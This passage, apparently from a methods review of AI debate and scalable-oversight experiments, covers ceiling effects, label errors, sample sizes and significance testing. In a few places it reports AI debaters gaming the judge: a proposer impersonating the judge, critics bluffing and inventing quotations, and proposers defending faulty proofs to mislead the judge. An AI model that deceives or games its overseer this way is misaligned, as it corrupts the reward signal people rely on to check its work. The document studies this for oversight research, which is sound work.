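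In one of these, a program used a formula for the average length of a random walk that gave 6 steps for the smallest branching case. A weak critique also calculated 6 but described the match as accidental, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique calculated 4, and the judge's probability fell to zero. The correct value is 5, so the program was wrong and the reward was right, even though the calculation that persuaded the judge was also wrong.

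Kenton and colleagues found something different when they used real training. In their preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn alongside the proposer did no better than no critic. Best-of-N may miss this because it only selects among answers the model already writes, whereas a proposer in training can learn a trick that defeats a fixed critic on one problem and use it on all the others.

### Win rates between checkpoints

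The win rate in self-play is a poor measure of progress. It is always 50% when both debaters have the same role. When a proposer debates a critic, the proposer's win rate need not be 50%, but it can stay constant while both improve.

Cross-play between checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from different stages of training, can reveal this. The following imaginary table gives the proposer's win rate:

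| | Early critic | Middle critic | Late critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early proposer | 60% | 45% | 35% |
| Middle proposer | 72% | 60% | 48% |
| Late proposer | 80% | 70% | 60% |

Later proposers win more often against any given critic, and later critics concede fewer wins to any given proposer. Someone who tested only proposers and critics from the same stage would see a 60% proposer win rate every time and might conclude that training had stopped working.

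Kenton and colleagues made this comparison with checkpoints separated by 5% of the training run. The proposer kept improving against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training, when its accuracy also levelled off. The critic improved against a fixed proposer for roughly the first 25%. They saw no clear sign of cycling, in which each new strategy beats the last one but loses to an older one.

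Such cycles are common in self-play. Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues found them with several training methods in a simple game (*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, 2020). OpenAI had its system for the video game Dota 2 play 20% of its games against older versions of itself so that it would not forget how to beat a wide range of opponents (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). Comparing neighbouring checkpoints could miss this kind of forgetting, so experimenters should also test late proposers against much earlier critics.

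Each comparison needs many debates. *ShuttleArena* (2026), a study of self-play in simulated badminton, reports that a win rate near 50% is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way after 200 rallies. With 200 independent debates per cell, some of the differences in the imaginary table would be hard to distinguish from chance.

The judge's weaknesses also distort cross-play results. A proposer that learns to impersonate the judge will beat earlier critics more and more often, and the table will appear to show steady progress. Only the proposer's accuracy at the same checkpoints can show whether its answers have improved.

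## Ceiling and floor effects

If adding a rebuttal round to a debate doesn't change the results, the rebuttal may be useless, or the cause may be a ceiling or floor effect. In a ceiling effect, the judge was already right so often that almost nothing was left to improve. In a floor effect, the judge was too weak to make use of the debate with or without a rebuttal. In either case, the experimenter learns little about whether rebuttals help.

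### When the judge is already right

If a judge is right 98% of the time, no protocol feature can raise its accuracy by more than 2 percentage points. In the experiment with fictional worlds, the larger judge was right in 98.1% of debates before it could check any claims, so checking could raise its accuracy by at most 1.9 points. Accuracy had much more room to fall, and checking lowered it by much more than 1.9 points.

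High accuracy often comes from a mixture of easy and hard questions. Suppose a judge always gets 80 of 100 questions right and guesses on the other 20, for an accuracy of 90%. A feature that raises accuracy on the hard questions from 50% to 75% raises overall accuracy only to 95%.

Easy questions can also make a harmful feature look harmless. Suppose a new rule lets the dishonest debater win 70% of debates on hard questions instead of 50%. If only 5 questions in 100 are hard and the judge gets all the others right, overall accuracy falls from 97.5% to 96.5%, a loss that few experiments could detect. The judge answers the easy questions from its own knowledge, so misleading arguments hardly affect those answers. An experimenter might conclude that the rule is safe, then use it on the hard questions for which debate is intended.

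Wells and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained proposers on competition mathematics. With the weaker Llama judge, training on correct answers gave the highest proposer accuracy, training without a critic gave the lowest, and two versions of debate came in between. They then used the same Qwen3 model as both judge and debater. This judge classified solutions almost perfectly from the start, and proposer accuracy no longer distinguished the four methods. A near-perfect judge gives almost the same rewards as an answer key, which leaves little for a critic to add. But proposer accuracy did not reveal that the critic still learned the same harsh attacks as with the weaker judge, or that the judge gradually rejected more correct solutions.

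A ceiling effect can also hide a real benefit. In preliminary runs for their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues found no advantage in letting the proposer reply to the critic, which they attribute to the judge already performing well. They then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, the reply improved both the verdicts and the proposer's accuracy, which nearly matched the result with the ordinary judge and no reply. Weakening a judge creates room for improvement, but it also changes what kind of help is useful, so the reply might not help in the same way when a capable judge faces harder problems.

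The practical ceiling can be well below 100%. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, macro-F1 in debate rose only from 0.833 to 0.837, just below the critic's score of about 0.86. If the judges were mostly adopting the critic's view, they could not do much better than the critic. This may be why neither a stronger judge nor a rebuttal made much difference.

### When the judge is too weak

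Gemma 7B, the weakest judge in the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, shows a floor effect. Its accuracy improved when it read the hidden source text but not when it read a debate, so it had room to improve but could not make use of the debate. An experimenter testing a protocol feature with Gemma as the only judge would probably find no effect, even if the feature greatly helped better judges.

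Weak judges can also make a protocol feature look harmful. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell significantly when debates went beyond two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo's stayed high. Showing the judge a few example debates with their correct answers raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about 6 points but made GPT-3.5-Turbo less accurate.

A judge's ability to solve problems is a poor predictor of whether debate will help it. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the visual puzzles, yet debate helped it judge other models' solutions. gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems, but debate made no detectable difference to its judging. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but a judge can evidently check an argument about an answer it couldn't find itself. *When does debate help a weak judge* describes a minimum level of ability that varies by subject.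 Judges below that level seldom test the critic's arguments, and they make elementary arithmetic mistakes when they try.

The choice of baseline can hide a floor effect. On mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20B had a macro-F1 of 0.750 when it saw only the solution, 0.682 in consultancy and 0.746 in debate. Debate scored higher than consultancy because consultancy made the judge worse, while debate left its score almost unchanged.

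### How much of the gap a protocol recovers

One way to allow for limited room is to report the share of the gap recovered, introduced earlier for judge accuracy. The same formula works for other measures:

gap recovered = (protocol − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the result without the protocol, and the ceiling is the result under the best conditions the experimenter can arrange. In the experiment with hidden stories, debate closed about 62% of the gap between the model judge's floor of 48% and its ceiling of 92.5%.

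In 2026, Kenton and colleagues applied the same formula to proposer accuracy. Their floor was the peak accuracy after training without a critic, and their ceiling was the peak after training on correct answers. Debate recovered about 45% of the gap, or (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63).

These percentages look similar, but the first represents an improvement of 27.6 points and the second an improvement of 2.1. The 45% is informative because it shows that 2.1 points was a large part of the 4.7 available. But when the gap is small, a slight error in the ceiling has a large effect. This is what happens to each result if the ceiling moves by one percentage point:

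| | Ceiling one point lower | Ceiling as measured | Ceiling one point higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden stories, model judge | 63% | 62% | 61% |
| Training on mathematics | 57% | 45% | 37% |

The ceiling in the second row comes from a single training run, so another run could easily have moved it by a point.

The choice of floor also matters. The mathematics model began training at slightly under 67% accuracy. If the floor were a starting accuracy of 66%, debate would recover 77% of the gap and training without a critic would recover 59%. This floor is equally reasonable, but the percentages would then measure how much of the possible learning took place rather than how much the critic added.

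The share of the gap recovered can exceed 100%, because the ceiling is a measured accuracy, not a maximum. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, the combined verdicts of several people were up to 98% accurate. With a floor of 60% and a ceiling of 89%, which came from individual readers, 98% accuracy means recovering 131% of the gap.

The share can also fall without verdicts getting worse. In the same experiments, consultancy recovered less of the gap as the judge models became more capable, because their accuracy rose both without help and with the whole story but hardly changed in consultancy. Readers can recognise such cases only if the experimenter reports the floor, the ceiling and the protocol's result along with the share.

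### Percentage points and log-odds

Another approach is to change the scale. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the number of right verdicts per wrong one:

log-odds = ln (accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

On this scale, the order of two improvements can reverse:

| Change in accuracy | Percentage points | Share of errors removed | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 70% | 10 | 25% | 0.44 |
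| 90% to 95% | 5 | 50% | 0.75 |

Percentage points are the better measure of practical benefit if every correct verdict is worth the same. Over 1,000 verdicts, the first change adds 100 correct ones and the second 50.

Log-odds are more useful for comparing the strength of two features tested on questions of different difficulty. Suppose a feature doubles the odds that the judge is right. Accuracy would rise from 50% to 67%, from 90% to about 95%, or from 99% to 99.5%. The gain shrinks from 17 percentage points to 0.5, but in log-odds it is always 0.69. Elo ratings use the same scale with different units, so the changes in the table correspond to about 77 and 130 points of truth advantage. The truth advantage can therefore keep growing after accuracy has levelled off.

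Near 100% accuracy, a single verdict can change the log-odds a lot. If a judge goes from 198 right verdicts out of 200 to 199, the log-odds rise by 0.70, almost as much as when accuracy rises from 90% to 95%. With 200 right verdicts, the log-odds are infinite. And if the judge is always right under both versions of a protocol, no change of scale will show which version is better, because the experiment didn't collect that information.

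Averaging over easy and hard questions can be misleading on the log-odds scale too. In the earlier example with 20 hard questions, total accuracy rose from 90% to 95%, a gain of 0.75 in log-odds, while accuracy on the hard questions rose from 50% to 75%, a gain of 1.10. Reporting results separately by difficulty is better than transforming the average.

### When the answer key is wrong

Some ceilings come from mistakes in the ground truth. If a share *w* of two-answer questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and the judge is equally accurate on all questions, then:

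measured accuracy = (1 − *w*) × true accuracy + *w* × (1 − true accuracy)

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores only 90%. A real improvement from 80% to 90% appears as an improvement from 74% to 82%, which is a fifth smaller.

A wrong label also causes the debater defending the truth to be recorded as dishonest. Suppose a judge is right in 95% of debates and 10% of labels are wrong. The measured dishonest win rate is then 14%, and in about two thirds of those wins the winner was defending the truth. The measured truth advantage falls from about 510 Elo points to 315.

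If the wrong labels are concentrated among the hard questions, a helpful feature can look harmful. Suppose that 12 of the 20 hard questions in the earlier example have wrong labels, and that a feature raises the judge's true accuracy on hard questions from 50% to 80%. True overall accuracy rises from 90% to 96%, but measured accuracy falls from 90% to 88.8% because the judge now disagrees with the wrong labels more often.

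Such concentrations are plausible given the automated review of BigCodeBench in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which found 552 ambiguous task descriptions, 358 faulty tests and 243 tests too weak to catch bad programs. One task depended on a constant that the test file never defined, so every program failed. Another required three files with identical names in one folder, which no file system allows. Some of these findings may be mistaken, but the review independently found nine of ten faults that users had reported publicly. Elasky and colleagues argue that such faults distort debate more than consultancy, because a critic has an incentive to look for places where the description and the tests disagree.

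A correct label can also measure the wrong thing. In trial debates on mathematics, a critic accepted the most important step of a proof without checking it, and the final number happened to be right. If the critic had pointed out the gap and persuaded the judge to reject the solution, the verdict would have counted as an error. The same researchers therefore left mathematics out of their paper's main results, but later added it to their LessWrong post.

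### Choosing questions with room to improve

Experimenters try to avoid both ceilings and bad labels when they choose questions. *When does debate help a weak judge* lists three datasets that the researchers abandoned because of poor labels (BigCodeBench, APPS and OMNI-Math) and four that their models had saturated "up to label accuracy" (ZebraLogic, the original ARC-AGI, Knights and Knaves, and HumanEval+). The few remaining errors on a saturated dataset may be errors in the labels.

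For its best-of-N experiments, Arcadia Alignment chose questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had answered correctly in one to four of eight attempts. With a critic and a rebuttal added, choosing the highest-scoring solutions still brought accuracy close to its maximum on two of the three kinds of task. This left little room for a more selective critic or rebuttal to help, so a ceiling effect may partly explain why neither did.

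The number of solutions the proposer can draw sets another limit. If a share *p* of its solutions are right and it draws *n* of them, even a perfect judge can help only when at least one is right:

highest possible accuracy = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

For *p* = 30%, the limit is 51% with two draws and 97% with ten. In the small tree used earlier to explain best-of-N, half the solutions were right and the proposer drew two, so the limit was 75%. The proposer had already reached that limit, so a better critic could not have raised its accuracy.

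Choosing questions because a model scored badly on them also causes regression to the mean. Suppose the model answers a certain kind of question correctly 70% of the time, and the filter keeps questions that it gets right between one and four times in eight attempts. About 19% of these questions will pass the filter by chance. The model's average score on them will be about 45% in those attempts but 70% in new ones. An experimenter who compared a new protocol's scores with the old ones would see an improvement of about 25 points even if the protocol did nothing.

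Running every protocol on the same new set of solutions prevents this false gain. The results may still apply only to moderately difficult questions, so Arcadia Alignment repeated its analysis on 30 randomly chosen questions. The general pattern was the same, although rebuttals helped more on visual puzzles. This sample still excluded questions that the model had answered correctly in all 50 attempts or in none, which was reasonable because choosing among solutions cannot change accuracy if they are all right or all wrong.

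The way questions are selected can also distort a ceiling. Khan and colleagues expected people with the whole story to score above 89%, because every untimed reader had answered the chosen questions correctly. But some of those correct answers must have been lucky, so new readers would probably make a few mistakes, putting the true ceiling below 100%.

Finally, low-scoring questions are more likely to have wrong labels. Suppose 5% of the labels in a two-answer dataset are wrong and a strong model is actually right 90% of the time. About 32% of the answers marked as errors would then be correct. Arcadia Alignment's requirement of at least one success would exclude a task that every program fails, such as the one with the undefined constant, but not an ambiguous task on which some programs happen to follow the interpretation that the tests expect.

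## Small samples and uncertain comparisons

Even when accuracy has room to rise, an experiment may include too few questions to show that it did. Suppose a judge is right in 75% of debates without a rebuttal round and 80% with one. The rebuttals may have helped, or the judge may have been lucky with the questions. An experimenter can calculate how large a difference luck alone would often produce, though no calculation can establish which explanation is correct.

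### The margin of error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. The experimenter wants to know the accuracy on the whole pool, and the standard error measures how far the sample is likely to be from it:

standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of questions)

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions for each task. At an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 128), or 3.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error, about ±7.5 points, so accuracy on the whole pool of questions could plausibly be from 67.5% to 82.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

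The 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that with fewer than a few hundred questions, this method usually makes error bars much too small, and recommends other methods. The problem is most obvious when a judge scores 100%. In the experiment with fictional worlds, the judge that could check 20 claims was right in all 39 debates, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the false side could never win. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, runs from 91% to 100% if the debates were independent, so the false side might win as many as 9% of debates.

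### How many questions a comparison needs

The difference between two protocols is less certain than either result, because both contain errors. If each protocol has its own set of questions, then:

standard error of the difference = √(standard error A² + standard error B²)

Suppose a feature really raises accuracy from 77.5% to 82.5%. With 128 questions per protocol, the standard error of the difference is 5.0 points, as large as the improvement.

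Experimenters usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below .05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the feature had no effect. Power is the probability of getting a significant result when the feature does have an effect of a given size. For 80% power, the requirement is:

questions per protocol = 7.85 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)²

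Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two accuracies. Detecting a rise from 77.5% to 82.5% takes about 1,000 questions per protocol. Detecting a rise half as large, from 77.5% to 80%, takes about 4,200.

If the true improvement is 5 points, an experiment with only 128 questions per protocol has about 17% power, so about five in six such experiments would fail to detect it. The rest would overstate it, because a difference has to reach about 10 points to be significant at this sample size.

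### Using the same questions twice

An experimenter can do much better by testing both protocols on the same questions. A hard question then lowers both accuracies, and its difficulty largely cancels out of the difference. Here is how the verdicts might overlap for the same improvement of 5 points:

| | Right with the feature | Wrong with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the feature | 72.5% | 5% |
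| Wrong without the feature | 10% | 12.5% |

The feature corrects 10% of the verdicts and spoils 5%. The other 85% are the same under both protocols, so they reveal nothing about which is better. The requirement for 80% power becomes:

questions = 7.85 × [share that changed − difference²] / difference²

This gives 7.85 × (0.15 − 0.0025) / 0.0025, or about 460 questions. Each question needs two verdicts, so the experiment takes about 930 verdicts instead of 2,000. The saving depends on how often the two protocols agree. If the feature corrected 20% of verdicts and spoiled 15%, the improvement would still be 5 points. But the experiment would need about 1,090 questions and 2,180 verdicts, so pairing would save no verdicts.

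McNemar's test applies this reasoning to right-or-wrong verdicts. A feature with no effect should spoil about as many verdicts as it corrects, so the test compares the two counts:

McNemar statistic = (corrected − spoiled)² / (corrected + spoiled)

A statistic above 3.84 means p < .05. At the rates in the table, 460 questions would produce 46 corrected verdicts and 23 spoiled ones, for a statistic of 7.7 and a p-value of about .006. With 128 questions, the counts would be about 13 and 6, for a statistic of 2.6 and a p-value of about .11. When the counts are this small, it is better to calculate the exact probability of a split at least this uneven, treating each changed verdict as a fair coin toss.

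*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used a paired bootstrap for measures such as macro-F1, which have no simple formula for the standard error. This method draws a new set of tasks at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and calculates the difference in macro-F1 between the two protocols on that draw. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

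Debate raised macro-F1 by 14.0 points for both the Qwen3.5-122B and the Gemini debaters, but the Gemini estimate is less certain. Its interval is 6.1 to 22.7 points, based on only 120 puzzles, while the Qwen interval is 10.5 to 17.8 points, based on 976 programming problems.

### Many verdicts on few questions

All these formulas count independent results. If 20 people judge a debate about the same question, they may all be right because the question is easy or all wrong because the honest debater missed an important quotation. Statisticians call this clustering, and they estimate its effect with a simple formula:

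effective number of verdicts = number of verdicts / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Here *m* is the number of verdicts per question, and ρ describes how alike those verdicts are. If ρ is 0, verdicts on the same question are no more alike than verdicts on different questions. If ρ is 1, the verdicts on each question are either all right or all wrong, so extra judges add no information.

In the main human experiment by Khan and colleagues, 21 judges each received a batch of 47 questions and gave 953 verdicts in all. These covered debate and consultancy, each in two versions, so there were about 238 verdicts per protocol and about five per question within each protocol. The next table shows the effect on the margin of error for an accuracy of 88%. The values of ρ are assumptions, chosen only to illustrate the formula:

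| Assumed ρ | Effective number of verdicts | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 238 | ±4.1 points |
| 0.2 | 131 | ±5.6 points |
| 0.5 | 78 | ±7.2 points |
| 1 | 47 | ±9.3 points |

Debate was significantly more accurate than consultancy both when people read finished transcripts (p = .001) and when they could question the AIs themselves (p = .048). If these tests treated every verdict as independent, dividing the sample size by 1.8 (the correction for ρ = 0.2) would raise the first p-value only to about .015, while dividing by just 1.2 would raise the second to about .07. The true correction is probably smaller for a comparison than for a single accuracy, because both protocols used the same questions and some of the shared difficulty cancels out. Verdicts by the same judge can also be alike, which the formula does not account for.

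Repetition on new questions is more convincing than either p-value. Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller experiments with other questions before the final one. Six of those experiments included consultancy, and debate had the higher accuracy in all six and in the final experiment. If the two protocols were equally good, seven results in the same direction would occur less than 2% of the time. The consistency is more impressive because the prompts and models changed between experiments, although the judges came from the same group.

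Questions can be clustered too. In the larger question sets for model judges, up to five questions could come from the same story. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on existing tests, with and without correcting for such clustering. The correction tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. Clustering also matters when planning an experiment, and *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) recommends counting sources as well as problems.

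Running several debates on one question does reduce some of the noise:

variance of the average = (variance between questions + variance within a question / *K*) / number of questions

*K* is the number of debates per question, and raising it shrinks only the second term. The experiment with fictional worlds had 318 debates on 106 questions, so *K* was 3. Miller gives an example in which the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. In that case, the 318 debates would be about as informative as 190 debates on separate questions.

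Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, just to reduce noise. At a temperature of zero, a judge that gives the right answer a 51% probability always picks it, while one that gives it 49% never does. This removes the random variation within each question but can increase the variation between questions, which repeating the same questions cannot reduce. When the judge answers without first writing out its reasoning, the experimenter can instead average the probabilities it gives to the right answers.

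### Testing many things at once

An experimenter who runs 20 independent tests of useless features has a 64% chance of getting at least one p-value below .05. The Holm correction guards against this. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, and caps each result at 1. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, the correction raises it to match.

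Carro and colleagues applied this correction both within and across their protocols, which strongly affects how their results look. The third column below shows how many people changed to the right answer and how many changed away from it. The fourth is an exact McNemar test on those counts, without any correction:

| Judges | Change in accuracy | Changed to right / to wrong | Uncorrected p | p after correction |
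|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, all 92 | +16.3 points | 19 / 4 | .003 | .028 |
| Debate, 45 with a false general belief | +24.4 points | 13 / 2 | .007 | .163 |
| Debate, 47 with a true general belief | +8.5 points | 6 / 2 | .29 | 1.0 |
| Consultancy, all 80 | −2.5 points | 16 / 18 | .86 | 1.0 |

The largest gain is not significant after the correction because it comes from about half as many people as the result in the first row. People with false beliefs account for 13 of the 19 changes to the right answer, so the lack of significance does not show that debate failed to help them.

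Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same general topic. Their accuracy rose about 8 points, from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% afterwards, with a corrected p-value of 1.0. This p-value is not directly comparable with the .028 for the 16-point gain, because the two come from different tests. Carro and colleagues could not use McNemar's test when the questions before and after differed, so they tested whether final accuracy was above 50%. Without the correction, that test gives about .14. The same test on the 92 people in the first row, who ended at 57.6%, gives about .18. Much of the contrast between the two results comes from pairing and correction, and very little from final accuracy.

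A significant gain in one group but not in another does not establish that the groups differ. The 8.9-point gap in final accuracy between debate and consultancy has a margin of error of about ±15 points. The 18.8-point gap between their changes in accuracy has a margin of about ±17 points, so its interval barely excludes zero, and even a modest correction for multiple comparisons would make the gap nonsignificant.

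A sample large enough to test one hypothesis can be far too small to test another. Carro and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed at least 200 people, or 20 for each combination of protocol and prior belief, to detect a medium-sized interaction between the two, and they recruited more than that. But with 20 people, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of ±22 points.

Researchers must also decide which tests to group when correcting for multiple comparisons. Elasky and colleagues report about 30 comparisons in several groups and leave the correction to readers. A Holm correction across the five main comparisons between debate and consultancy leaves the three gains significant. The p-value for the weakest gain, in the Claude Opus pair, rises from .003 to .009. If all 30 comparisons were treated as one group, the simpler Bonferroni correction, which multiplies every p-value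 by the number of tests, would raise it to .09. Correcting the five main comparisons separately is reasonable because they address the paper's central question, but the choice is more convincing if researchers make it before seeing the results.

### Five debaters on a graph

When researchers plot accuracy against debater skill, the sample size is the number of debaters. Running more debates per debater makes each point more precise but doesn't add points.

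With five debaters, the correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be significant at p < .05. With 20, about 0.44 is enough. If the true correlation is 0.6, an experiment with 20 debaters would detect it about 80% of the time, but one with five would do so less than a quarter of the time. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used five debaters, so the lack of a clear trend on some of their tasks is weak evidence that no trend exists.

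The 20 debaters in the tournament by Khan and colleagues came from only four language models, so they are not independent points. If most of the variation is between models, the effective sample size is closer to four, and the correlation would have to reach 0.95 to be statistically significant.

The explanation for when a critic helps has a similar weakness. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models, and the critic's advantage over the judge was larger in all three pairs that debate helped than in the two it did not. A measure unrelated to debate would produce this ordering by chance one time in ten. They also considered two other explanations, which did not fit. If three unrelated measures each had an independent one-in-ten chance of fitting, at least one would fit 27% of the time. The transcripts also support the explanation, but Elasky and colleagues rightly call it a hypothesis.

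The same limit applies to elaborate experiments with few problems. Arcadia Alignment's test of more selective critics included up to 2,500 scored debates per problem but covered only 28 problems. Arcadia calculated uncertainty with a nested bootstrap, which resamples the problems first and then the results within each problem. Resampling all the debates as one pool would have made the estimate look far too precise. If the benefit of a selective critic varied between problems with a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error on the average benefit would be about ±6 points, however many debates there were per problem.

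### Training runs and unequal tuning

In a training experiment, the sample size is the number of training runs. Two runs of the same method can reach different accuracies because the random seed affects things like the order of the problems and the answers the model samples. If runs that differed only in their seed had a standard deviation of 1.5 points in accuracy, the difference between two single runs would have a margin of error of about ±4 points, even with unlimited test questions. Wells and colleagues trained with one seed, so they could not measure this variation.

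They also spent more effort tuning the prompts for debate than for its rival. This can bias a comparison in two ways. The first is selection by luck. Suppose an experimenter tries ten equally good prompts, each with an independent error of 3.8 points, and keeps the one with the highest score. That prompt will appear about 6 points better than it is. The exaggeration is smaller when the prompts are all tested on the same questions, and testing the chosen prompt on new questions removes it.

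The second bias remains on new questions, because tuning can produce a better prompt. If only the debate prompt is tuned, debate's measured advantage includes the effect of tuning as well as that of the protocol. The experimenter can guard against this by giving both protocols the same number of tuning attempts, or by checking whether the result holds with several prompts.

For the Qwen3.5-122B debaters, the simpler judge prompt described earlier gave an interval of 4.5 to 10.3 points for debate's advantage, instead of 10.5 to 17.8. The two intervals do not overlap because a bootstrap measures only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, so adding more tasks would not have revealed the effect of the prompt.

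The simpler prompt was not fairer for every judge. Elasky and colleagues found that it lowered gpt-oss-20B's macro-F1 under every protocol, including from 0.787 to 0.732 in debate. This was partly a formatting problem, as the share of debate verdicts that a program could read fell from over 99% to 87%. The longer instructions had apparently also helped this judge format its answers.

### When a difference is not significant

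A small experiment will usually find no significant difference even if the protocol feature it tests is helpful. Researchers often report such results, and readers take them to mean that the feature is useless. The confidence interval is more informative, because it shows which effects the experiment has ruled out.

For the two pairs that debate did not help, macro-F1 changed by +1.4 points (interval −0.9 to +3.7) and −0.2 points (interval −3.4 to +3.1). Elasky and colleagues calculated that they had 80% power to detect effects of about 3.3 and 4.6 points. They therefore conclude that debate did not help by more than about 3 to 5 points, not that it had no effect. This negative result is useful because the other pairs gained at least 14 points with the same prompt.

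Carro and colleagues are less careful when they compare their two debate conditions. Final accuracy differed by only 0.8 points between people who answered the question they had read about and those who answered a related one, which they take as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. But the interval for that difference runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points, so the benefit could be much smaller on related questions, or larger.

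To show that a feature makes no important difference, an experimenter has to decide in advance which effects are too small to matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that range. Suppose any effect under 3 points is unimportant, and 15% of verdicts change when the feature is switched on. If the feature truly has no effect, the usual equivalence test, which uses a 90% interval, needs about 1,400 paired questions to have an 80% chance of demonstrating this. Kenton and colleagues found that accuracy did not change significantly when they cut debates from three rounds to one, but that result falls well short of this standard on any single task. With 128 questions and the same share of changed verdicts, the margin of error would be almost ±7 points.

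The experiments with critics provide stronger evidence about rebuttals. In the three pairs that debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 94% to 99% of tasks. Accuracy cannot change by more than the share of verdicts that change, so rebuttals changed accuracy on these tasks by at most 1 to 6 percentage points, depending on the pair.

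## The same protocol features under different metrics

Rebuttals made a difference in two experiments that measured the proposer's answers as well as the verdicts, mostly for the better but for the worse on one task. An experimenter who measured only verdicts might reasonably drop rebuttals if they left almost every verdict unchanged. Results on judge questions, word limits and speaking order conflict in similar ways. The choice of metric explains part of the conflict, and differences in the judges, tasks and rules explain the rest.

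### Extra rounds and rebuttals

Khan and colleagues found that extra rounds, in debates of up to six, did not make model judges more accurate, and that the weaker judges got worse. They suggest that the dishonest debater became more persuasive as the debate went on.

Another of their measurements suggests the opposite. The model that selected the debaters' drafts gave the dishonest debater's arguments a lower probability of winning in each successive round, while the honest debater's arguments did better. The rating method could explain the dishonest debater's decline. The model rated each draft from the transcript so far, the new argument, and a placeholder sentence for the opponent's reply. The dishonest debater therefore had no real opposition in the first round, but from the second round the transcript included the honest debater's case.

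The placeholder doesn't explain why the honest debater's probabilities rose. Later rounds may have made the model more confident of answers it already favoured, which would leave accuracy unchanged. The agent score difference would still change, because it uses the judge's probabilities instead of only the verdicts.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared three rounds of debate with one and got a null result. They called this a mildly negative sign, but added that trained debaters might learn to use later rounds to answer their opponents.

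The rebuttals in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also changed few verdicts, but they may have changed how some judges worked. In the two pairs that debate did not help, the share of correct verdicts that involved some independent checking by the judge was higher with rebuttals than without, at 31% versus 16% for gpt-oss-20B and 53% versus 25% for Qwen3-4B. These figures come from samples of transcripts. Debate did not improve either judge's macro-F1 with or without rebuttals, and more checking is useful only if the judge can do it well.

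The training results are more favourable. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge in 2026, letting the proposer reply to the critic kept both the judge's Matthews coefficient and the proposer's accuracy higher. With the reply, the weakened judge's coefficient started lower than the ordinary judge's did without one, but fell at a similar rate. They suggest the rate of decline may matter more for the proposer's accuracy than the starting level.

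The critic often bluffed or invented quotations from the solution, and the proposer learned to answer in capital letters and accuse the critic of misconduct. The judge still focused more on the mathematics with the proposer's reply than without it.

Some of the benefit could also come from slower training. Each training example updated the model on one randomly chosen turn, so the proposer's first answer was the target in about a third of examples when there was a reply and half when there was none. Training less on the first answer could delay judge hacking, but it does not obviously explain the higher accuracy.

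In Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments, a rebuttal raised the proposer's accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on proofs written in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. On the proofs, the proposer's win rate rose as its accuracy fell, which suggests that the rebuttals were misleading the judge. The proposer had instructions never to concede, so it defended faulty proofs as firmly as sound ones. The judge had to answer "yes" or "no" without writing out any reasoning.

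A longer debate also involves more computation, so Arcadia Alignment tested whether proposers could do as well by thinking for longer. It let them reason for up to the length of the longest debate transcript. Debate still led to higher accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles, but the extra reasoning worked better on the proofs.

Rebuttals can improve a proposer's answers without changing any verdicts. Suppose a judge gives a wrong solution a 70% chance of being correct and a correct solution a 60% chance. After rebuttals, the figures are 65% and 80%. The judge accepts both solutions before and after, so accuracy, macro-F1 and the Matthews coefficient stay the same. But a proposer that keeps the higher-scoring solution now keeps the correct one instead of the wrong one.

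The metric cannot be the whole explanation, because Kenton and colleagues found no advantage for the reply when they used their ordinary judge, even in training. The studies also differ in who spoke last. Debaters wrote each round simultaneously in the three studies where extra rounds or rebuttals did not help, while the proposer spoke last in the two studies where rebuttals made a difference. The apparent effect of another round could therefore be partly an effect of speaking order. An experimenter could test this by comparing the proposer's reply with a simultaneous final round of the same length.

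The three null results are therefore evidence about whether rebuttals make verdicts more accurate with today's debaters. The experiment with a weakened judge provides direct evidence about training, and the best-of-N results provide indirect evidence.

### Questions from the judge

Human judges were equally accurate in debates with and without questions, but Khan and colleagues found that questions made every model judge they tested less accurate. GPT-4-Turbo wrote all the questions and the other models judged the resulting transcripts, so the experiment doesn't show whether a weaker judge would benefit from asking about the points that confuse it.

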